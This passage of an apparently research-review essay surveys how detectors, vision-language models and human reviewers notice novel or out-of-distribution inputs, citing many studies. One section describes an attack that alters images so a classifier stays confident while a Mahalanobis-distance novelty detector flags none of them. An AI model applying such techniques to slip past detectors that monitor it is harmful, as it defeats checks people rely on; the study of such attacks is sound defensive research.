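At the largest setting for CIFAR-10 photographs, an ε of 16, the change was about as large as the content of the original image, and the objects dissolved into coloured noise. The classifier still gave the correct label with almost 100% confidence. Borji set the threshold of each detector to flag 5% of ordinary photographs. In a small pilot, five people also tried to name the objects and could answer "cannot tell". These are the results:

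| Size of the change (ε) | People named the object | People answered "cannot tell" | Softmax and energy scores flagged | Mahalanobis distance flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 6% | 0% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 63% | 11% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 0% | 100% |

The softmax and energy scores flagged none of the altered images, although they flagged 5% of ordinary ones. Coloured noise scored as more familiar than a normal photograph because Borji made the images with a search that raised the classifier's certainty, which also lowers any novelty score based on that certainty.

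The Mahalanobis distance detector flagged every altered image, including those that people could name as easily as the originals. It therefore responded to the change in the features, regardless of whether a person could still recognise the object.

People's answers tracked the damage more closely. They said "cannot tell" for 7% of unaltered images and 83% of the most altered ones. But at the middle settings of 5 and 8, they gave a wrong name about a quarter of the time instead of saying they couldn't tell. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 12 to 19 answers per row of the table. At the largest setting, the 95% confidence interval for the share of objects named correctly was 0% to 25%.

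People's accuracy fell partly because the images were changed so much. Random noise of the same size reduced their accuracy to 5%, about as low as Borji's alterations did. The classifier, however, could still label the images Borji altered.

Detection rates depended heavily on the choice of detector and network. Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all altered images for a larger network trained on ImageNet, but only 43% to 50% for a small vision transformer. A nearest-neighbour detector flagged none, perhaps because the alterations mostly changed the length of the feature vectors, which that detector ignores.

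An attacker can also avoid Mahalanobis distance. Borji changed the search so that it minimised

classification loss + λ × Mahalanobis distance

With a small weight λ, the share of images the detector flagged fell from 100% to 0%. The images remained just as heavily altered, and the classifier still labelled at least 99% of them correctly. The attack worked even against a detector fitted to different data, so the attacker needed to know the type of detector but not its exact settings.

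Under the standard proposed by Zhu and colleagues, a detector should accept these images because the classifier labels them correctly. That would be awkward for a reviewer, who can't check the label against an image that looks like noise. Being unable to verify a diagnosis may be a reason to take another photograph, even if the diagnosis is correct.

These images came from a search with full access to the classifier, and a camera is unlikely to produce anything similar. On house numbers, a more ordinary kind of novel image, the softmax score flagged 53% and Mahalanobis distance 70%. The gap between 0% and 100% applies to deliberate attacks and does not show the usual difference between the two detectors.

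### How little has been compared

All of these tests gave people favourable conditions for noticing unusual images. Their only task was to examine the images, and many were novel, including half of the small photographs and about one in six of the skin images. Reviewers who have another task and seldom see a novel input would probably miss more.

Most of the tests also had few participants, and the one with small photographs had only one. Only the skin test had professionals look for material outside a classifier's training in the kind of image they work with. Combalia and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, no earlier study had identified a group of skin lesions on which experts did better than algorithms.

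The tests also cover few kinds of novelty. They all used images, so they can't show how people and detectors would compare on hospital records. Only the giant objects were odd because of their context, and people had to find them rather than report that they were odd. Nobody compared people with detectors on far novelty, perhaps because a person would easily reject a street photo among chest X-rays.

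Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Developers can still submit algorithms for evaluation on the 2019 skin images. A team could run current detectors on the images the dermatologists saw, set each detector's threshold to match the dermatologists' false alarm rate, and compare how often the detectors and the dermatologists catch diseases that were not in the training data.

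## Whether models that handle images and text notice oddities

A vision-language model is a general-purpose model that takes images and text and answers in text. Developers train such models on images and captions from much of the internet. That training data probably includes pictures of scars and psoriasis, which were missing from the training data of the skin classifiers that Combalia and colleagues tested. A vision-language model could therefore recognise many inputs that are novel to a narrower system. But it is hard to say what would be novel to the larger model, and outsiders usually can't inspect its training data to find out.

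Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that, for these models, novelty can no longer be usefully defined as belonging to a category missing from the training data. They instead count an object as out-of-distribution if it has little to do with the picture's main subject or looks unlike its usual form. By this definition, a picture is novel when it conflicts with what the training data would lead one to expect, as with a boat in a bathroom.

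To collect such cases, the team selected objects that several models for matching images with words had paired poorly with their names. Ten vision-language models did notably worse on these objects, even though the objects belonged to common categories. Some of that drop was to be expected, because the team had picked objects that related models handled poorly.

Developers can use broadly trained models to find unusual images in two main ways. They can measure how well an image fits a list of names, or they can ask the model what is unusual.

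### Comparing an image with names

Models such as CLIP turn an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers and give the pair a higher score if they belong together. Lin and colleagues show that the ideal score follows a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, c) = ln [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))]

Here x is the image and c is the description. PMI measures how much more likely the description is given the image. If 1% of all images show a scar but this one has an 80% probability of showing one, the PMI is ln 80, or about 4.4.

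The model's actual score also contains a term that depends only on the image, which makes scores for different images hard to compare. Softmax removes that term. If s(x, cᵢ) is the score for the name of known class i, a simple novelty score is

S(x) = 1 − maxᵢ exp(s(x, cᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, cⱼ))

Suppose the known classes are mole, melanoma and wart. A photograph of a mole scores 6, 3 and 1 on these classes. Softmax converts the scores to probabilities, which gives "mole" 95%, and the novelty score is the remaining 5%. A photograph of a scar scores 2, 1.5 and 1, so "mole" gets only 51% and the novelty score is 49%.

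Like the ordinary softmax score, this detector can miss an unfamiliar image when one name fits it rather poorly but the others fit much worse. If the picture of the scar had scored 2, −3 and −4, "mole" would have received 99% of the total. A developer can reduce the problem by adding names of things outside the known classes, which requires thinking of those things but not collecting pictures of them. If "scar" were on the list and scored 6, it would receive 98% of the total, and the detector could flag the image.

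Some detectors use descriptions of "normal" and "abnormal" images instead of class names. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) questions whether the meaning of the words contributes much once such a detector has been trained on images. It replaces correct medical descriptions with ones from the wrong dataset, or with substitutes that contain no text. If the meaning contributes little, developers can't expect a detector to find a new kind of oddity from a written description.

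### Asking what is unusual

*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) uses 361 real photographs and screenshots from Reddit forums about confusing, irritating or unsafe things. Of these, 309 contained at least one oddity and 52 were normal. Five people described anything odd about each image, and experts turned their descriptions into a list of 334 oddities. The researchers then asked eight models to describe what was odd.

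GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did best, with an F1 score of 57%. F1 combines the share of oddities that a model finds with the share of its reports that are right, so a model with 57% on both would get this score.

The models did much better once someone had pointed out the oddity. All eight then correctly explained why it was odd in more than 80% of cases. Missing objects were among the hardest oddities to notice, with a detection score of 28%, but the easiest to explain, at 95%. The models often had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it to the picture. They also flagged normal things as odd. One model flagged a star next to an elevator button, although such a star commonly marks the ground floor.

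CAVE has no separate human score, because people's judgements define the right answers. It also contains only oddities that somebody noticed and posted online, so it can't show what people overlook.

Models can also struggle with simple visual differences. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) introduced SalBench, which asks models to name the features, such as colour or size, that make one object in a picture differ from the rest. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 89% on computer-generated grids of simple shapes but only 48% on photographs. Its score on photographs was no better with the object's position provided (47%) or a red box around the object (43%), so finding the odd object was probably not the main difficulty. An object in a photograph can differ in several ways, and naming exactly the right ones is harder than noticing that it stands out.

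In *FlySearch* (Pardyl, Matuszek and colleagues, 2025), models had to find an out-of-place object themselves, such as a giraffe in the street. They controlled a simulated drone over a city or a forest and had at most ten moves to reach the object. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the ten models, succeeded in 35.5% of the 200 scenes. In one city scene, all three commercial models identified a yellow taxi as the odd object instead of the tank next to it. One model mislabeled the giraffe as a dog.

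These results partly reflect poor flying. When the researchers told Gemini which object to look for, its success rate rose only to 46.5%. People did not do the search for odd objects, but in a similar search for named objects in the city, untrained people succeeded 67% of the time and Gemini 41.5%. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what newer ones can do.

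Models and people can be compared more directly on oddities in the order of events. For *What's the Catch?* (2026), Hradil and Sánchez Villegas swapped two neighbouring frames in half of a set of short video frame sequences showing driving, diving or colliding objects. They told the models that a swap might have occurred and asked for a yes or no answer. On a sample of 72 sequences from each of four collections, people were right 75% to 92% of the time. The five main models, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, scored between 48% and 57% on the full test, where guessing gives 50%.

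The same models did far better when the researchers replaced a frame with random noise, and the best reached 99.6% on one collection. A noise frame looks unlike any normal frame, which makes it a case of far novelty, whereas swapped frames each look normal and are odd only in context. Because noise is so conspicuous, the gap may exaggerate how poorly the models handle time. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model was better at detecting swaps, and Hradil and Sánchez Villegas tested none of the leading commercial models.

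### When expectation overrides the picture

A model can also miss an oddity by reporting what is usually there. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing is Believing* with ViSiP-Bench, a collection of 4,500 pictures of rare but possible situations. The questions about the pictures contain no hint that anything is unusual. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. Asked what he had written, most of the well-known models answered 114.

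Each model first answers the multiple-choice question without the picture, which reveals its expectation. It then answers again with the picture. The researchers measure how often it keeps to its expectation when the picture contradicts it:

adherence rate = times it repeats the expected answer / questions where that answer is wrong

GPT-5.5 wrongly gave the expected answer to 26% of these questions, Gemini 3 Flash to 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 30%. All three models date from late 2025 or 2026. GPT-5.5 answered 70% of the questions correctly, so about 87% of its mistakes repeated the expected answer, compared with about 33% if they had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. Most of its mistakes therefore seem to come from expectation rather than general difficulty reading the pictures.

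Asking Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, to reason step by step made the problem worse, raising its adherence rate from 43% to 48%. In CAVE, similar instructions improved the scores of most models, though not those of the Qwen model. The task may matter as well as the model. Reasoning can help a model compare the picture with what is normal when it has been told to look for something odd. Without that instruction, reasoning may just make the usual answer more likely.

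In Ma and colleagues' results, larger models seem better on average at overcoming their expectations. In one family of models, the adherence rate fell from 52% for the smallest to 30% for the largest, and other families showed similar declines. Ma and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better, but that holds only for some categories of question.

ViSiP-Bench has no human score, but a similar test does. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) generated pictures that contradict common sense, such as a burning ice cube, and wrote six questions about each. People scored 96%. GPT-4.1, the best of the eight models, scored 60%, compared with 86% on ordinary pictures.

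Under this score, a picture counts as correct only if all six answers are right, which makes the difference look larger. If the answers were independent, a model that got 92% of individual questions right would score about 60%, and one that got 97.5% right would score 86%. GPT-4.1 also had an unusual advantage because the researchers used it to write the picture descriptions and the questions. They published the test in November 2026, but the models are much older.

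A model can answer questions about ordinary pictures correctly by relying on what such pictures usually show. When the researchers replaced the images with noise, the models still answered an average of more than 95% of one type of common-sense question correctly. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a similar result from twelve other tests, in which many of the models' answers stayed the same when the image was severely or even totally blurred. A high score on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice an unusual one.

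In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen models got no questions right about animals with the wrong number of legs, although they counted almost perfectly in a version designed to avoid the influence of expectation. After training on simple drawings of animals with various numbers of legs, they answered 22% to 35% of these questions correctly, but the improvement did not carry over to other objects.

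Models were also weak at careful inspection in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested them on 85 visual problems that require repeated looking, such as counting faces within a boundary. Three people averaged 96%, while GPT-5.5 solved 11% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. These were puzzles rather than novel inputs, but a model that can't inspect a picture thoroughly may miss a small oddity even when nothing misleads it.

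### Unfamiliar names in text

Text given to a model can include a name that was very rare in its training data or absent from it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how Google's Gemma 2 models process such names. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. Across basketball players, films, cities and songs, some features responded to names the model could recall facts about, and others responded to names it couldn't.

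When the researchers then strengthened the features for unknown names, the model declined questions about people familiar to it, and when they strengthened the features for known names, it invented facts about people unfamiliar to it. The features came from the model before it was trained as a chat assistant, yet they also affected when the assistant declined to answer, so chat training had apparently made use of an existing signal.

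*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features associated with being unable to answer are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. The researchers asked the model which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. Nothing suppressed those features, and the model declined to answer. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "basketball".

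The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he had not written. It probably recognised the name strongly enough to suppress its default refusal, although it could not recall a suitable paper. This failure resembles the problem of near novelty, because a familiar name can make an unfamiliar question seem answerable.

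Klin and colleagues found that people can also quickly decline to answer when nothing relevant comes to mind. Both language model studies tested models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at checking whether they know the requested fact.

A model may also react to missing information without declining to answer. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) tested reasoning models on problems with essential visual information removed. The models reconsidered their reasoning more often than on complete problems, but still had limited ability to abstain. This reconsideration would help a reviewer only if it appeared in the final answer.

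### Asked and not asked

The models in CAVE and FlySearch were asked to look for something odd. In *LADBench*, Kondapalli, Radovanovic and colleagues (2026) compared how models respond with and without such a request. They generated more than 1,000 pictures with a fault that should be obvious to people, such as a mailbox in the middle of a road. They first gave each model a picture without any text. If the model did not mention the fault, they showed it the picture again, told it that something was wrong and asked it to find the problem.

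The researchers also showed the models about 100 normal photographs, with and without the same statement. These results combine the two steps for the faulty pictures:

| Model | Faults found without a hint | Faults found in total after the hint | Wrong answers on normal photographs without a hint | Wrong answers on normal photographs with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 69% | 3% | 80% |
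| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 78% | 1% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 73% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35% | 77% | 1% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29% | 64% | 0% | 54% |

Without a hint, the models missed about half or more of the faults but hardly ever raised a false alarm. With the hint, they found many more faults but also invented faults in most of the normal photographs. A greater willingness to report faults doesn't fully explain this change. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had still distinguished faulty photographs from normal ones as well as it did without a hint, it should have detected almost every fault at a false alarm rate of 70%, but it detected only 78%. However, the model had to name the right fault to get credit, whereas any invented fault counted as a false alarm.

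The hint was also untrue for the normal photographs, so some models may have accepted what they were told. When the researchers suggested there might be an anomaly and asked the models to look closely, the share of wrong answers fell to between 1% and 56%. Users who want to know whether an image is unusual are therefore better off asking an open question. The false alarm rates without a hint may be too low, since the normal pictures were real phone photographs, often of landscapes, and the faulty ones were computer-generated scenes.

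A narrow task can make models report oddities even less often. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as air trapped around a lung. When asked for all important findings, four models reported the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the emergency in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

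Flagship models from three developers varied just as much. In a smaller set of 24 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the emergency in at most 9% when asked only about the nodule, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, although only nine of its answers to the ordinary nodule request were usable in the comparison. The developer seemed to matter more than model size.

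Shin also added a yellow star to chest images, much as Drew and colleagues had added a gorilla. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting ribs. When asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected, it nearly always mentioned the star, but it also reported artificial objects in 36% of images that had none. The evidence comes from small test sets, and other language models judged most of the answers.

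One objection is that a model told to assess a nodule is only following instructions. Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla were too, since they had been told to count passes. But the model can be shown the same image again with an open question, and it will usually report the star, whereas a person who missed something may remember it only faintly. This doesn't help a reviewer who reads only the first answer.

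A second model can also answer the open question. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each narrow report against the original case, it found the omitted emergency in all 24 cases. It also raised an alert in three of 24 cases without an emergency.

What people notice also depends on what they are asked. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether they could rule out melanoma. Kates and colleagues found that readers easily spotted an out-of-place sentence when told to look for one, but many doctors missed it during an ordinary reading.

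Telling people that they are missing things can also produce false alarms, as it did with the students whom Kunar and colleagues misled about their error rates. But neither Kondapalli and colleagues nor Shin tested people on the material they gave the models, so their results can't show whether people would, without being asked, notice more of the faults than the models did, or would invent as many when told that a normal photograph contained one.

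## Whether reviewers notice when an automated system meets an unusual case

Reviewers usually see a case together with the system's answer. An implausible answer can make them look again at a case they would otherwise have passed over, but they have little reason to look further when the answer is plausible.

### Broken legs

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl described a situation in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula accurately predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may not include one, but a person can easily see that a broken leg makes a trip to the cinema unlikely.

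Meehl thought people should rarely overrule formulas. In all of the roughly 20 comparisons available by 1954, statistical methods had predicted at least as well as clinicians' informal judgement. Meehl and others later added that people treat too many ordinary details as exceptions and so spoil more predictions than they correct.

Even a perceptive reviewer can do this. Suppose the formula gives yes-or-no answers, so that overriding a wrong answer makes it right. Let e be the share of cases the formula gets wrong, H the share of wrong answers the reviewer overrides, and F the share of right answers the reviewer overrides. The reviewer changes the overall accuracy by

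H × e − F × (1 − e)

If the formula is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who overrides 84% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones corrects 84 errors but introduces 144. A reviewer with the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion, who overrides 50% of the wrong answers and 2.3% of the right ones, corrects 50 errors and introduces about 21. The reluctance that makes people miss rare targets can therefore be an advantage when the formula is usually right.

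In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who overrode an AI system's advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Some participants saw only the system's overall advice, while others also saw explanations, separate advice based on each type of input, or both. With both, the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. The share rose because people followed correct advice more often, but they did not get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

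In Meehl's example, unlike most of the novel inputs discussed so far, the formula never receives the unusual fact, which is the one about the leg. Its inputs look normal, so a detector that monitors them has nothing to flag. The reviewer needs information that the formula lacks. When the oddity is in the input, the reviewer only has to notice it.

### Adjusting sales forecasts

Many companies use software to predict demand from past sales and then let staff adjust the forecasts for events missing from the software's data, such as a promotion next month. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it.

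In an earlier account of the same research, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin suggest that a large adjustment takes nerve, because senior managers may notice if it goes badly wrong. Forecasters therefore tend to make one only when they have reliable information about a coming event. Many small adjustments seemed to be responses to random movements in sales, which people readily explain. Some forecasters seemed to make tiny changes just to show they were doing their job. At a food manufacturer, forecasters adjusted 91% of the forecasts, which seems too many for all of them to have been unusual cases.

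The direction of the adjustment also mattered. More than a third of the upward adjustments at the three companies were in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute mainly to optimism. All the adjustments together reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, it would have fallen by more than 20 points.

At the fourth company, a retailer, forecasters' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock the company needed to avoid running out, rather than the most likely level of demand. A reviewer's override can look like a mistake simply because the reviewer is estimating a different quantity from the model.

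Newer evidence casts doubt on how often forecasters find real broken-leg cues, the rare facts that justify overriding a model. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, though large downward adjustments usually helped. The paper found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues instead. Outside information can help people improve on a model, but only if they recognise which information matters.

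### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare agency

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases also received a "mandatory" label, and a screener who didn't want to investigate one needed a supervisor's approval.

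The county later discovered that a glitch had distorted some scores. For example, some database queries had wrongly returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports in which the screeners had a choice.

Screeners investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. They handled scores that were too low better. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. These outcomes support the screeners' decisions and do not come from the risk model.

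The screeners did take the tool into account. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. But they may not have noticed that particular scores were wrong. A screener who weighed the score together with the call and the records would also investigate more of the underestimated cases, because those contained other signs of risk.

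For the families, it makes little difference whether the screener detected an error or just relied on other evidence. It matters more for repairing the system, because a correct decision alone doesn't alert anyone to the fault. The tool displayed only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have detected the glitch if they had also seen the inputs. They add that screeners might instead have trusted the displayed inputs and checked the original records less.

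Screeners could still consult those records, which contained the correct information even when the tool had read it as zero. They had time to do so, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe all of this helped but could not test each factor separately. It is an open question whether people who have always worked with a score would do as well.

The screeners also did not correct overestimated and underestimated scores equally. The highest range was the only one in which they were clearly less likely to investigate cases with overestimated scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Experts may scrutinise a recommendation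 more closely when it points towards the outcome they most want to avoid.

### A flat with more bathrooms than bedrooms

The Allegheny screeners could use information beyond the model's inputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice an oddity in the inputs themselves. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a simple model.

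One invented flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, a strange combination of two ordinary numbers. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the flat far too high.

In the first experiment, all participants saw the same facts about each flat and the model's predictions, but only some saw its workings, including how much it added for each bathroom. Those who saw the workings stayed closer to the model's excessive price, although one might expect the workings to expose the mistake. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to a typical American level, had the same result.

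The model made people's estimates more accurate for ordinary flats. But for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with the model did worse than people without it, though still better than the model alone.

In the third experiment, participants estimated the price of every flat before they learned about the model. Seeing how the model worked no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. They may have noticed the odd layout because they had to think about the flat before they saw any other numbers.

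Another possible explanation was that guessing the model's prediction influenced people's own estimates. In the first two experiments, they had to make this guess first, and those who knew the model's workings could guess its high price more accurately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues removed this step in the fourth experiment, but people who saw the workings were still worse at correcting the price, so the guess can't have been the only cause. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself.

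Some participants in the fourth experiment also saw a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's price, and there was no longer a significant difference between those who saw the model's workings and those who didn't. The message appeared only beside flats that were unusual, whereas warnings from a real detector would include false alarms.

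These participants weren't estate agents, and they worked with one simple model. But the results suggest that people can overlook a mistake even when they know enough to recognise it, since almost anyone who noticed three bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat would find them strange.

### Defendants younger than the training data

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people on inputs outside a model's training range. In two tasks, people predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release or commit another crime within two years. The models were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and the novel cases were younger. In the third task, people identified someone's profession from a short biography. The novel biographies had fewer than 281 characters, shorter than any in the training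 data.

Each task had 1,296 participants, and each participant judged ten familiar and ten novel cases. These are the accuracies of people without any help and of the model alone:

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, novel cases | Model, novel cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
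| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

People with the model's help did worse than the model alone on familiar cases in every task. They came closer to it on novel cases but never did significantly better. The gap narrowed in large part because the model did worse on novel cases. In the two tasks about defendants, the test cases were split evenly between the two outcomes, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The model was right on about 55% of the novel cases in those tasks, so its advice was of little use.

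People agreed with the model's predictions about 10 percentage points less often for the younger defendants in the pretrial and reoffending tasks. In the pretrial task, they also agreed with fewer of its wrong predictions. But the same thing happened in that task among people who never saw the predictions, so it can't have been a reaction to the model's answers and doesn't show that people noticed the model was handling unfamiliar cases. People's judgments of young defendants may simply differ from the model's predictions.

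In the profession task, people agreed with the model slightly more often on the short biographies. Liu, Lai and Tan suggest that the texts were too short for people to feel confident in their own answers, although people working alone did better on them than on longer ones. Chiang and Yin, in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), also found that people relied more on a model when its inputs differed from the training data, and that participants thought they would do worse on those inputs themselves.

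An unfamiliar case can therefore lower both the reviewer's confidence and the model's accuracy, so the reviewer may depend on the model when it is least reliable. This risk should be smaller when the input is novel only to the model, as when a skin classifier that was never trained on scars is shown one.

Showing people the model's predictions made them more likely to agree with wrong ones in all three tasks. Liu, Lai and Tan hoped that interactive explanations would help. People could change a defendant's age, for example, and see whether the prediction changed. Participants in the tasks about defendants found these explanations more useful than fixed ones, but they did not become more accurate or agree with fewer wrong predictions.

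### Looking at the case first

Several of these results favour having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Many laboratory studies already work this way, because it provides a convenient measure of reliance. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first prices a flat at $800,000, sees a model's price of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has given the model a weight of 0.5. For choices between categories, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a similar measure, which is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as how often people switch to the advice when it is wrong and differs from their first answer.

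The experiments with flats suggest that asking people for a first answer can itself help them notice an oddity. These measures, which ask for a first answer, may therefore underestimate how often reviewers accept wrong advice when the machine's answer is on the screen from the start, as it is in many workplaces.

A first judgement also takes time. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research which found that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too heavily on automated advice. The retailer in the forecasting study made over 26,000 forecasts a week, and its four forecasters adjusted only about 8% of them. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings adjusted more of the early forecasts and accepted later ones as they tired. If reviewers behave the same way, they are less likely to look properly at an unusual case near the end of a long list.

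### Knowing what the model has learned from

Reviewers often have to work out for themselves when a model is reliable. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who receive little feedback judge a model by whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This is a reasonable way to judge how it will handle similar cases, but a dermatologist could watch a skin classifier get hundreds of obvious moles right and learn nothing about how it handles a disease missing from its training data.

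A published accuracy figure can mislead reviewers in the same way. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that people often have to use AI systems on data from unknown distributions, where accuracy measured on familiar data may not hold. A statement of the training range, such as "trained on defendants aged 25 and over", would be more useful because reviewers could check each case against it.

Liu, Lai and Tan varied the help people received, but not whether they knew the model's training range, so their experiment can't show how much stating that range would help. Stating it should help most when the limit is something a reviewer can easily see, such as age or the length of a text. A list of the eight diagnoses a model was trained on would help a dermatologist who recognises a scar, but not one who mistakes the scar for a carcinoma.

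Nobody can write such a short list for general-purpose language models, so users have to look for other clues. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed people using ChatGPT to answer factual questions. The participants took contradictions within an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable. They also looked for sources to check the details.

Contradictions can reveal a wrong answer, but a wrong answer can also be consistent. Looking up a source can expose that kind of mistake too, because the source doesn't depend on the model.

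## Combining detectors and people

Suppose a detector misses 30% of novel inputs, a person misses 40%, and each wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the novel inputs. A hospital that acts whenever either flags an input then catches 88% of novel inputs and raises false alarms on 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of familiar ones. If the hospital acts only when the person confirms the detector's flag, it catches 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% and raises false alarms on 0.05² = 0.25%.

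### When both miss the same inputs

The result depends on how far the misses overlap. Let b be the share of novel inputs that both miss. Acting on either flag catches 1 − b, and acting only on confirmed flags catches 0.3 + b. Every percentage point of overlap therefore takes a point from the first rule and gives it to the second:

| Overlap of misses | Caught if either flags | Caught if the person must confirm |
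|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30% |
| Independent | 88% | 42% |
| Some inputs hard for both | 80.5% | 49.5% |
| Complete | 70% | 60% |

The third row shows that misses can overlap even if the person never sees the detector's answer. It assumes that half the novel inputs are easy and half are hard. The detector catches 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, and the person catches 90% and 30%. Their overall miss rates are still 30% and 40%, but now they both miss many of the same hard inputs.

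Earlier evidence is mixed on whether a person would catch what a detector misses. Xu and colleagues found that people's errors in naming distorted objects differ from those of most models, so a person should catch some of what a model gets wrong. But people and detectors both tend to overlook marks that look unlike what they are attending to or relying on. None of these studies measured whether a person and a detector miss the same novel inputs.

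False alarms can overlap too. If both flag the same blurry but familiar photographs, asking the person to confirm doesn't remove those false alarms.

Part of the gain from acting on either flag comes from accepting more false alarms, which a detector can also do alone. If scores follow normal curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, loosening this detector's threshold until it wrongly flags 9.75% of familiar inputs would raise its detection rate from 70% to about 81%. The person adds about 7 percentage points beyond that if the misses are independent. If the misses overlap completely and the false alarms don't, the hospital would do better to loosen the threshold and leave the person out. Confirmation's 42% detection rate compares well with that of the detector alone, which would catch about 26% of novel inputs if its threshold were strict enough to wrongly flag only 0.25% of familiar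 ones.

The two rules also require very different amounts of work. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, 10 of them novel, if the hospital acts on a flag from either the detector or the person, someone must examine the inputs that the detector passes, about 9,500. The detector and the person would together find about 9 of the 10 novel inputs and raise about 970 false alarms. If the hospital acts only on detector flags that the person confirms, the person examines only the flagged inputs, about 507, and the hospital acts on about 4 novel inputs and 25 false alarms.

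About 1.4% of those 507 inputs are novel, compared with 0.1% of the whole stream. The higher rate should help a reviewer, since people miss more targets when targets are rare, but it is still lower than the rate in most experiments on the low-prevalence effect. The reviewer could get used to dismissing flags and then dismiss a correct one.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

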